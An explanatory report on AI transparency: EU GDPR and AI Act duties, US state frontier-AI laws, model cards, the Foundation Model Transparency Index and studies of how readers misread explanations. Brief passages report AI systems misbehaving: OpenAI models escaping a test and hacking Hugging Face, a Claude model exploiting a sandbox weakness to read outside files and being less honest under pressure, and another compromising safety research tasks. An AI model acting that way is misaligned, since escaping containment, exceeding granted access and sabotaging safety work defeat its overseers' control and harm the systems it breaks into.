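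The earlier example of the loan officer is harder to classify. If she weighs each case and often departs from the score, the decision isn't fully automated, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15. If she approves whatever the score suggests, the applicant probably does have that right. The applicant can't easily tell which is true, because it depends on how the officer makes decisions inside the lender's office.

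### When a company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify as a trade secret, which EU law defines as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The EU court ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much that person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

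Under this rule, somebody who has seen the formula decides whether the secret is real and how much of it the applicant needs. With the lender's old formula, for example, a court might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, but keep the exact number of points confidential. A company also can't withhold everything just because one part is secret.

The procedure is slow, and few people would go through it over a phone contract, as CK did. When the EU court ruled in February 2025, she had already waited more than five years for someone to enforce the 2019 judgment, and her case still had to go back to Vienna.

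### Files, instructions and explanations under the AI Act

The GDPR protects people whose data a company uses. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more audiences, and its most detailed documentation rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts.

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring network is both. If its staff wrote the old one-line formula by hand, that formula would probably fall outside the Act, which does not treat rules defined solely by people as AI. The GDPR would still apply.

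Article 11 requires the provider to prepare a technical file for the authorities and keep it up to date. The file describes the system's purpose, its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned the data. It also contains signed and dated test reports, and accuracy figures for the particular groups the provider intends the system to be used on. If the lender prepared the file properly, an official would find figures in it like the 8% and 14% of good payers whom the old formula wrongly refused.

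Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. If someone complains after seven months, the logs may already be gone, unless another law, such as banking regulation, requires the lender to keep them longer.

National authorities can ask for the file, the logs and the training data. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if tests and documents have not been enough. Starting with tests and documents works for problems such as unequal refusal rates, but not for a planted backdoor, because test results may never give an authority a reason to look further.

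Other public bodies benefit too. An equality body investigating discrimination can obtain the documents through the national authority, in accessible language and machine-readable form.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is, when it may fail, how a person should supervise it, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The system must also be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. So if nobody has tested the lender's software on self-employed applicants, the provider should tell the loan officer this in the instructions.

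Affected people get less information, and they get it from the deployer. The deployer must tell them when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them. If the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask under Article 86 for a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision.

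Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right applies even if a human makes the final decision, so the applicant does not have to work out how independent the loan officer is. But the Act does not define "main elements". A lender might say that the score was one of three things the officer considered, and that missed payments and a short time in the job counted against the applicant. It is unclear whether the lender would also have to say what would have changed the result. Article 86 leaves rights under other EU laws in place, so an applicant whom the software refused automatically would still do better to rely on the GDPR.

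For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including lending and recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, so nobody independent has to check the technical file before the system goes into use. The Act requires an outside body to be involved only in certain cases, such as some biometric systems and products that already need independent certification.

### A later start for high-risk systems

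The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union postponed most of them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The EU explained that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

These are the main dates after the amendment:

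| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation of newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which covers Article 86 |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Files, logs, instructions and notices for high-risk uses such as lending and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
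| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, stresses that the Act's general starting date did not move. Because the amendment did not change Article 86, people have formally had the right to an explanation under that article since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

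A second provision weakens the right further. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means Article 86 applies to almost nothing before that date. A court might read the provision more generously, but an applicant refused a loan today would be unwise to rely on that.

The provision also gives companies a reason to deploy early. A private lender that starts using its network in November 2027 could stay exempt from these rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. It is debatable whether retraining the network every month on fresh data would count as a significant change. If it did, the lender would lose the exemption.

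The amendment also changes what people can find out by letting small companies, and somewhat larger ones, use a simplified form for the technical file. That is reasonable for a firm with ten employees, but its scoring software can treat applicants as unfairly as a big bank's.

Another change helps companies that adapt existing products. If the lender buys a general chatbot system and turns it into a tool for scoring loans, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then give the lender the relevant technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid the duty, so a cautious provider has good reason to include one.

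The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models, has also gained powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give it access to a system. It may appoint independent auditors to help. These powers are much stronger than those METR had at Anthropic. However, the Office decides when to use them, so companies may be audited but do not face regular audits.

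### One form for three readers

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. They must document each model for the authorities and give a different set of information to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

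The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a questionnaire called the Model Documentation Form that covers the first two duties. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 53 and show that it does in some other way.

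Each item on the form is marked for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers, or some combination of them. Take an invented model with 73.4 billion parameters, which its developer trained using 2.42 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The three readers would get the following:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
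| Computing power used in training | 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations | In the order of 10²⁴ | Nothing |
| Key design choices in training, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended uses and maximum input size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When they get it | When the AI Office asks | When the AI Office asks on their behalf | Without having to ask |

The precision affects what each reader can check. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training data. From its figures, the AI Office could therefore estimate the amount of training data:

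2.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 7.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.5 × 10¹² tokens

If the developer reported 5 trillion tokens elsewhere on the form, the figures would roughly agree, but if it reported 20 trillion, the Office would have good reason to ask questions. A national authority doing the same calculation with its less precise figures would get anything from about 1.7 trillion to 33 trillion tokens, so it would probably see nothing wrong with a report of 20 trillion.

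The rougher figure is enough for some purposes. For example, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the order of magnitude shows that this model's training took fewer.

A downstream provider that retrains someone else's model could end up with extra legal duties just because the form omits the original model's training compute. The company may become the legal provider of a new model and have to document it. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which is about 8 × 10²³ operations for the invented model. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a fallback limit instead. For a model without systemic risk, that limit is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which is 24 times lower.

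The form doesn't explain why downstream providers aren't told how much compute was used in training. The reason is probably commercial, because a downstream provider may also be a competitor and could use the figure to roughly estimate what the model cost to make. Downstream providers can ask for more information if they need it to understand what the model can and cannot do or to meet their own legal duties. The developer should normally answer within 14 days but may withhold confidential business information.

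The developer keeps the authorities' version until the AI Office asks for it. A national authority must go through the Office and may ask only for what it strictly needs for supervision. This protects trade secrets well, but a mistake on the form can go unnoticed for years if nobody asks to see it.

Affected people don't appear on the form. If the lender built its tool on this model, the applicant would have to get her explanation from the lender, which would not have received the developer's account of the model's main design choices.

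### Public records in Britain and the United States

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The requirement also covers some public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. There are exemptions, for example for national security.

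Each record has two tiers. The first briefly explains in plain language what the tool does and why the department uses it. The second is for readers with more specialist knowledge and covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the wider decision, which model and data it uses, what the risks are, and how people can appeal. It also covers the alternatives the department considered, which makes the record one of the few official forms to address business-model transparency as well as the technology.

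The tiers are easier for readers to use than the EU's form because anyone can open both tiers. A jobseeker who finds the summary too vague can read the technical part, or show it to someone who understands it. A British version of the Portuguese system that rates people's risk of long-term unemployment would need such a record if a central department used it. The record would describe the system in general but would not explain an individual jobseeker's rating.

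American states have focused on the developers of the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has since amended it to resemble California's law. Illinois has also passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

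These laws differ from the European ones in whom they inform and who enforces them, but almost none of them requires a regular independent audit:

| Rules | Who gets information | Independent audit | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Affected people | Not required | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities, deployers and affected people | Outside assessment for some systems only | National authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office |
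| AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers; a data summary for the public | Not in Article 53; the code asks for outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions | AI Office |
| UK recording standard | The public, in two tiers | Not required | The government itself, by policy and without statutory fines |
| SB 53 | The public; the state's emergency office | Not required | California's Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
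| RAISE Act | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required | New York's Attorney General, with up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The New York law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The developer must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it need not disclose how much access they had or what level of assurance their findings deserve.

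New York's government gets more information than the public does. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the new office within 72 hours. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be combined and anonymized, so it may show how many serious incidents there were without showing which companies were responsible.

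Unlike the procedure in CK's case, New York's lets the developer decide what to remove from a published document, without an official's prior approval, for reasons that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. That copy is useful if the Attorney General investigates later, but it does little to help someone reading the published version now.

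The law gives these reports some legal force. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them in good faith and they are reasonable at the time. The state can also fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. But the developer writes that framework, much as the lender chose its own five-point limit, and can make compliance easier by keeping its promises vague.

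The original RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, but the amendment dropped this requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new office can still add reporting or publication requirements. Without an audit, the state will depend heavily on incidents coming to light and on employees who speak up. SB 53 specifically protects such employees, whereas the amended New York act has no section on them and leaves their protection to general employment law.

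None of this would help a loan applicant turned down by an American lender. She would have to rely on older law, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give applicants the specific main reasons for a refusal. That duty applies whether the lender made the decision by hand or with a neural network.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and New York copied that definition. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the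 hack*).

California has since moved towards audits without requiring them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two further laws. SB 813 creates a group of state-approved verifiers whom developers may choose to hire. A developer that hires one can cite the audit if someone later sues it over harm from its AI, though the audit won't settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence, but doesn't require developers to use them.

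In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to recommend by 16 November whether and how to require independent verification. He also asked about placing auditors inside companies and about wider incident reporting. Moses expects most new bills to take effect only in the January after they pass, so even a quick decision could leave California's developers reporting on themselves for some time.

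## What do developers disclose, and do readers understand it?

Because the law rarely requires an audit, most people who want to know how an AI model behaves depend on what its developer writes about it. They may stay uninformed because the developer withholds information, or because they don't find or misunderstand what it publishes. More disclosure solves only the problem of withholding, and it can make the information people need harder to find.

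### Model cards and system cards

Many developers describe a model in a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The proposed card is a short document that explains what the model is for, which uses the developer advises against, what data the developer used to train and test it, and how well it works for different groups of people. One example card in the paper describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

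A system card is supposed to cover the whole product, including the safeguards around the model. But *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards focus on the model and leave out things like access controls, logging and limits on how often someone can use the system. Readers therefore can't tell from the title "system card" what a document covers.

Model cards for leading models are no longer short. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Free Systems' website *Model Cards* lists GPT-6 Astra's at 28,000 words, or about two hours of reading.

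The cards include some unflattering findings. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It also reported that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running, to read files outside the sandbox.

Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded the alignment section six days later. The additions included a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A change log at the top lists the revisions, but people who had read the first version would have had little reason to return to the card.

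Developers do not agree on what belongs in a model card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models. Google wrote about training data and sustainability, xAI mostly about refusals and misuse, and Meta about its model's environmental footprint. Anthropic included an assessment of the model's welfare. Of 100 other cards from Hugging Face, more than 90% covered the model's architecture and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability at all.

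Developers disclose even less about the people whose work goes into a model. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, each out of 5. The average score was 1.77, and 55% of the scores were zero because the card contained no evidence for that aspect. Most of the neglected aspects concerned social and labour issues.

### What companies withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of what developers disclose. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as the EU's "general-purpose model". The first edition appeared in 2023. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and scored 13 companies.

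The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four are about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing the size of its training data and another for explaining how it enforces its usage rules.

Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the Index team searched public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

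| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
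| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index team |

The average for 2025 was 40.69. (Wan and colleagues give a second, lower score for both Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but only the scores in the table produce that average.)

Companies disclosed most about the rules and safeguards for using their models. They earned 69% of the points for acceptable use policies, but only 26% for computing power, 25% for data on how people use the models, and 15% for the properties of the training data.

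Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. Four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards work.

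### Did transparency really fall by 17 points?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The five companies that left the Index after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to about 49.

Even those six points partly reflect changes to the indicators, since 55 of the 100 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some had also become stricter. A company could once earn a point by vaguely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

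There is better evidence of a decline in disclosure: individual companies have stopped publishing details they used to release. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the same detail for its 2025 model. Meta previously gave the type and number of its training chips, but in 2025 it gave only the type and the total processing time. It also released no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

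Companies usually cite competition or security as reasons for withholding information. Those reasons can be valid, but the scores suggest that companies also have considerable choice about what they disclose. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM may have risked less by disclosing them. It sells to businesses, which have more use for such information than ordinary consumers do, and it put the cost of its small Granite model at about $10 million, far less than a leading model costs.

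### What a score leaves out

EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, criticised the first edition of the Index for measuring how well a company documents a commercial product rather than how transparent its model is. Releasing a model's parameters and training data, which lets other researchers check the developer's claims, earned only three points out of 100. EleutherAI also called the Index "mostly pay-to-win" because a large company could hire people to write something for each indicator. The critics had an interest in the matter because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought the Index had marked unfairly, or belonged to institutions involved in that model.

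The 2025 edition addresses some of this criticism. It scores only companies, and its indicators call for more specific information. But releasing a model's parameters still earns one point, the same as publishing a roadmap of future products.

A company's score still depends partly on the effort it puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because more open companies are more willing to take part, but writing a report also lets a company disclose facts that nobody could have found elsewhere.

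A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question, by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it. IBM received 80% of the points for usage data and Writer received 100%, although both said they lacked key information about how their customers use the models. This is fair to honest companies, but a reader who sees "100%" will probably expect usage figures.

Mamirov and colleagues rate xAI at about 80%, near the top of their ranking, although it shares last place in the Index. They looked at a newer xAI model, used only public documents, and had three language models vote on how complete each part was. They gave 45% of the weight to critical risks and safety tests and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use. Readers can't make much use of either ranking unless they know which questions count most towards the score.

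Disclosing information doesn't show that readers understand it. In its report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM listed risk scores such as 0.85 for "explicit content" and noted that a high score is good. An engineer who knows the test can compare that score with another model's, but a parent choosing a chatbot for a child can't tell whether 0.85 is good enough.

### Published but hard to find

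Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they studied. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so a reader who finds it in one document can't assume that the next uses the same section name.

Even experts can overlook information that companies have made public. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the Index team compared its own search with that of its AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant public information that the team had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and the team found information that the agent had missed for eight. The team's search took weeks, but experts had to check the agent's results because they included irrelevant material that looked relevant.

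Readers can miss information that a developer has disclosed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the result in its card, but the Simula researchers object that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Someone who read only the summary could get the wrong impression, even though Anthropic had withheld nothing about that result.

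People also skip documents that are directly in front of them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictional social network. Of these students, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

### What 400 people said they needed

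For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Genevieve Smith and colleagues compared users of generative AI with people who know more about it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end users, 94 builders (who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (who work in or advise on AI regulation).

The survey covered 13 features. Six appear while someone is using a system: labels for AI content, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, statements of what the system should not be used for, sources, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). The other seven are training data information, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy policies, and ways to complain or seek a correction.

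Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also said whether it was available in the AI tool they had used most recently or one they used regularly. The researchers put both answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted one from the other:

importance = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4 × 100

availability = "yes" answers ÷ ("yes" + "no" answers) × 100

gap = importance − availability

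Suppose 100 people give a feature an average rating of 4.2, which makes its importance 80. If 36 of them say it is available, 44 say it isn't and 20 don't know, its availability is 36 out of the 80 who said yes or no, or 45%, and the gap is 35 points. If the people who don't know were counted as "no", availability would be 36% and the gap would be 44 points.

The main results were:

| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
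|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice meets their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Average gap over 13 features | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |

The average gaps in the table come from the paper's main text. A note to one of the paper's charts gives slightly different averages of 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0.

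All three groups rated the features about equally important, so the difference comes almost entirely from what they believed was available. For example, 80% of builders said their tool provided privacy information, compared with 66% of end users. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders know better where to look and how to read what they find. But the groups may also have had different tools in mind, and the survey did not check which features those tools had.

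"Don't know" answers do not count towards availability, which matters most for the features that are hardest to see. Of the 400 respondents, 121 did not know whether independent audits were available, compared with 10 to 35 for each of the features that appear during use. If audit reports exist, they have failed to reach those 121 people, but the gap does not include that failure.

The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and 110 through their own professional networks. People who know AI transparency researchers may be unusually well informed about the subject. The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about whether most builders came from Prolific or from those networks. More than two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa. Seven said they lived in the United States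 Minor Outlying Islands, which have no permanent population, so at least a few people probably answered carelessly.

None of this easily explains away the difference in awareness. If end users knew system cards as well as builders do, only a very unrepresentative sample would show awareness at 29% among end users and 73% among builders. Even end users who had heard of system cards rated them less useful than builders did, at 69 out of 100 compared with 80.

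The researchers also asked which three features would be most useful in a particular situation. A statement of what the system should not be used for was chosen by 12% of end users when the question was about the location of the magnetic North Pole, and by 44% when it was about a headache lasting more than four hours. Only 4% chose an independent audit in the headache case. Someone with a headache needs to know when to see a doctor and can reasonably leave the audit report for others to read.

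### Experts misread explanations too

Technical training doesn't guarantee understanding. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The participants used two popular tools that chart how each input affects a model's predictions, one based on the Shapley values described earlier.

In the observed sessions, the model predicted people's incomes from census data in which the researchers had planted errors. For example, they had changed some high earners' ages to 38, so the chart showed a sudden jump at that age. This should have made a careful reader suspect the data, but some participants accepted the jump or found a reason for it. In the survey, few could accurately describe what the charts showed, but many trusted the tools, partly because they were publicly available and widely used.

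The charts were technically correct and contained the clue that something was wrong. More disclosure or a better search function would not have helped these readers.

*The Who in XAI*, first released in 2021 by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, examined how a background in AI changes how people perceive AI explanations. People with and without that background watched robots fetch supplies in a dangerous landscape. One robot explained its reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed unexplained numbers from its internal calculations.

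People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those without one tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence. Those with an AI background thought the numbers could help them diagnose the robot's behaviour, even though they couldn't tell what the numbers stood for. The study measured perceptions, so it can't show how much either group understood. It does suggest that technical readers may be misled by their own habits.

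People can also prefer an explanation they understand less well, so a company that asks customers only which version they like may choose the wrong one. For *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021), Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues gave experts and laypeople charts and written explanations of a model's predictions. The laypeople preferred the charts but understood them significantly worse. Combining charts with text improved their understanding without making the explanation harder to use.

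Showing people a model's formula can make them less likely to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw a model's estimates of apartment prices, some with the calculation and others without it. People who saw a simple formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them. If the lender prints its formula on every refusal letter, an applicant may check the arithmetic and overlook an incorrect number of missed payments.

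### Explanations written by language models

Lenders and developers can't write a separate explanation for every reader by hand, but a language model could do it cheaply. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a large Google experiment on how much plainer wording helps. Theo Guidroz and colleagues had a language model simplify 31 texts while trying to keep all the information. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either the original or simplified versions, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the content.

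Readers of the simplified texts scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the questions, or about one extra correct answer in 25. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical research articles, 3.5 for legal texts, and 3.8 for texts on aerospace and computer science, which are probably the closest to a system card. A gain of that size is worthwhile when a rewrite costs almost nothing, but most misunderstandings would remain.

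Everyone in that experiment got the same simpler text, so the experiment did not test whether a doctor and a patient would each learn more from a version written for them.

In another test, on credit scoring, David Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn Shapley values into a short narrative about why an applicant had received a particular result (*Tell Me a Story!*, 2025). People who read the narrative answered comprehension questions correctly significantly more often than people who saw only the values. But the narrative has the same limits as the values it explains, and it can sound natural even where another method would have divided the influence among the inputs differently.

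A language model can also leave out information. *MetaGAI* (2026) tested how well such models write model cards and data cards from research papers and other sources. One version of Qwen3 invented almost nothing but omitted 21% of the fields it should have filled in. Giving it the full set of sources barely helped. Even readers who check every sentence in a card are unlikely to notice a missing warning.

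Readers may also take length as a sign of quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to test questions. People overestimated how often the answers were right when they came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

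This result suggests that the confidence indicators all three groups in the survey wanted could help, provided that they reflect the model's actual accuracy. One of the survey's sample answers read "I am 96% confident that this answer is correct". A model can produce that sentence whether or not it is right 96% of the time, and most users have no way to check.

Besides publishing information, developers could measure how often readers fail to find or understand it. Suppose a company wants to know whether its users understand that it trains models on their chats. It could give 200 users ten minutes to find the answer on its website, and show another 200 the relevant paragraph. If 40% of the first group and 70% of the second answer correctly, making the paragraph easier to find could raise the share of correct answers by roughly 30 points. The 30% who saw the paragraph and still answered incorrectly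 need a clearer one. If the company can't find a relevant paragraph to show the second group, it hasn't told its users about the practice.

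## Does transparency give people good reason to trust AI?

Someone who has found and understood a system card still has to decide whether to trust the system. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI called trust a prerequisite for using AI and regarded transparency as key to it. The argument has three steps: transparency gives people evidence about a system, the evidence shows whether the system deserves trust, and people give or withhold trust accordingly.

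### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust from trustworthiness. People give or withhold trust, while trustworthiness depends on whether the other party is honest, competent and reliable. Opinion polls measure only trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures don't show how often either group tells the truth.

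Bernard Madoff stole billions from investors who trusted him. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles. A campaign to raise trust in general would have helped the parents but harmed the investors. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argues that the goal should be for people to place and refuse trust intelligently, rather than to trust more.

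The argument that transparency gives people good reason to trust AI can fail at every step. Disclosure may not give people evidence they can use. O'Neill gives the example of consent forms, which are often so complex that patients sign them without understanding them. A signed form protects the doctor from liability but doesn't help the patient judge the doctor.

Evidence can also make people or systems seem more trustworthy than they are. Untrustworthy people have to hide their dishonesty, because an obviously false promise wouldn't deceive anyone. But even figures reported honestly can mislead. O'Neill points out that school league tables based on exam passes treat all subjects as equally hard. Mei and colleagues warn that someone could use charts of how much each input influences a system to persuade critics to trust it when they shouldn't.

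Finally, people may not adjust their trust to the evidence. O'Neill observed that polls generally reported declining trust during the same decades that institutions had to account for more of what they did. Malpractice explains part of the decline, but she suspects that some accountability systems improved how institutions behaved without giving outsiders anything they could judge for themselves.

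### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a way researchers can test. Someone trusts an AI model if she believes it will keep to a "contract" and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract can be any expectation of the model, such as that it is accurate or doesn't discriminate by race. Asking whether someone trusts a system therefore requires specifying the contract. A loan applicant might trust the lender's AI model to treat everyone by the same rule but not trust it with her personal data.

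A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, and a user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks professional, that trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. The user may well be right that the model is trustworthy, since well-funded projects often have both good interfaces and good models.

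Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse without changing its appearance, and measuring trust again. Suppose the lender's officers accept 85% of the network's recommendations on a set of old loan files. The lender then secretly substitutes a version that makes far more mistakes. If the officers still accept 84%, hardly any of their trust was warranted, but if they accept only 50%, much of it was.

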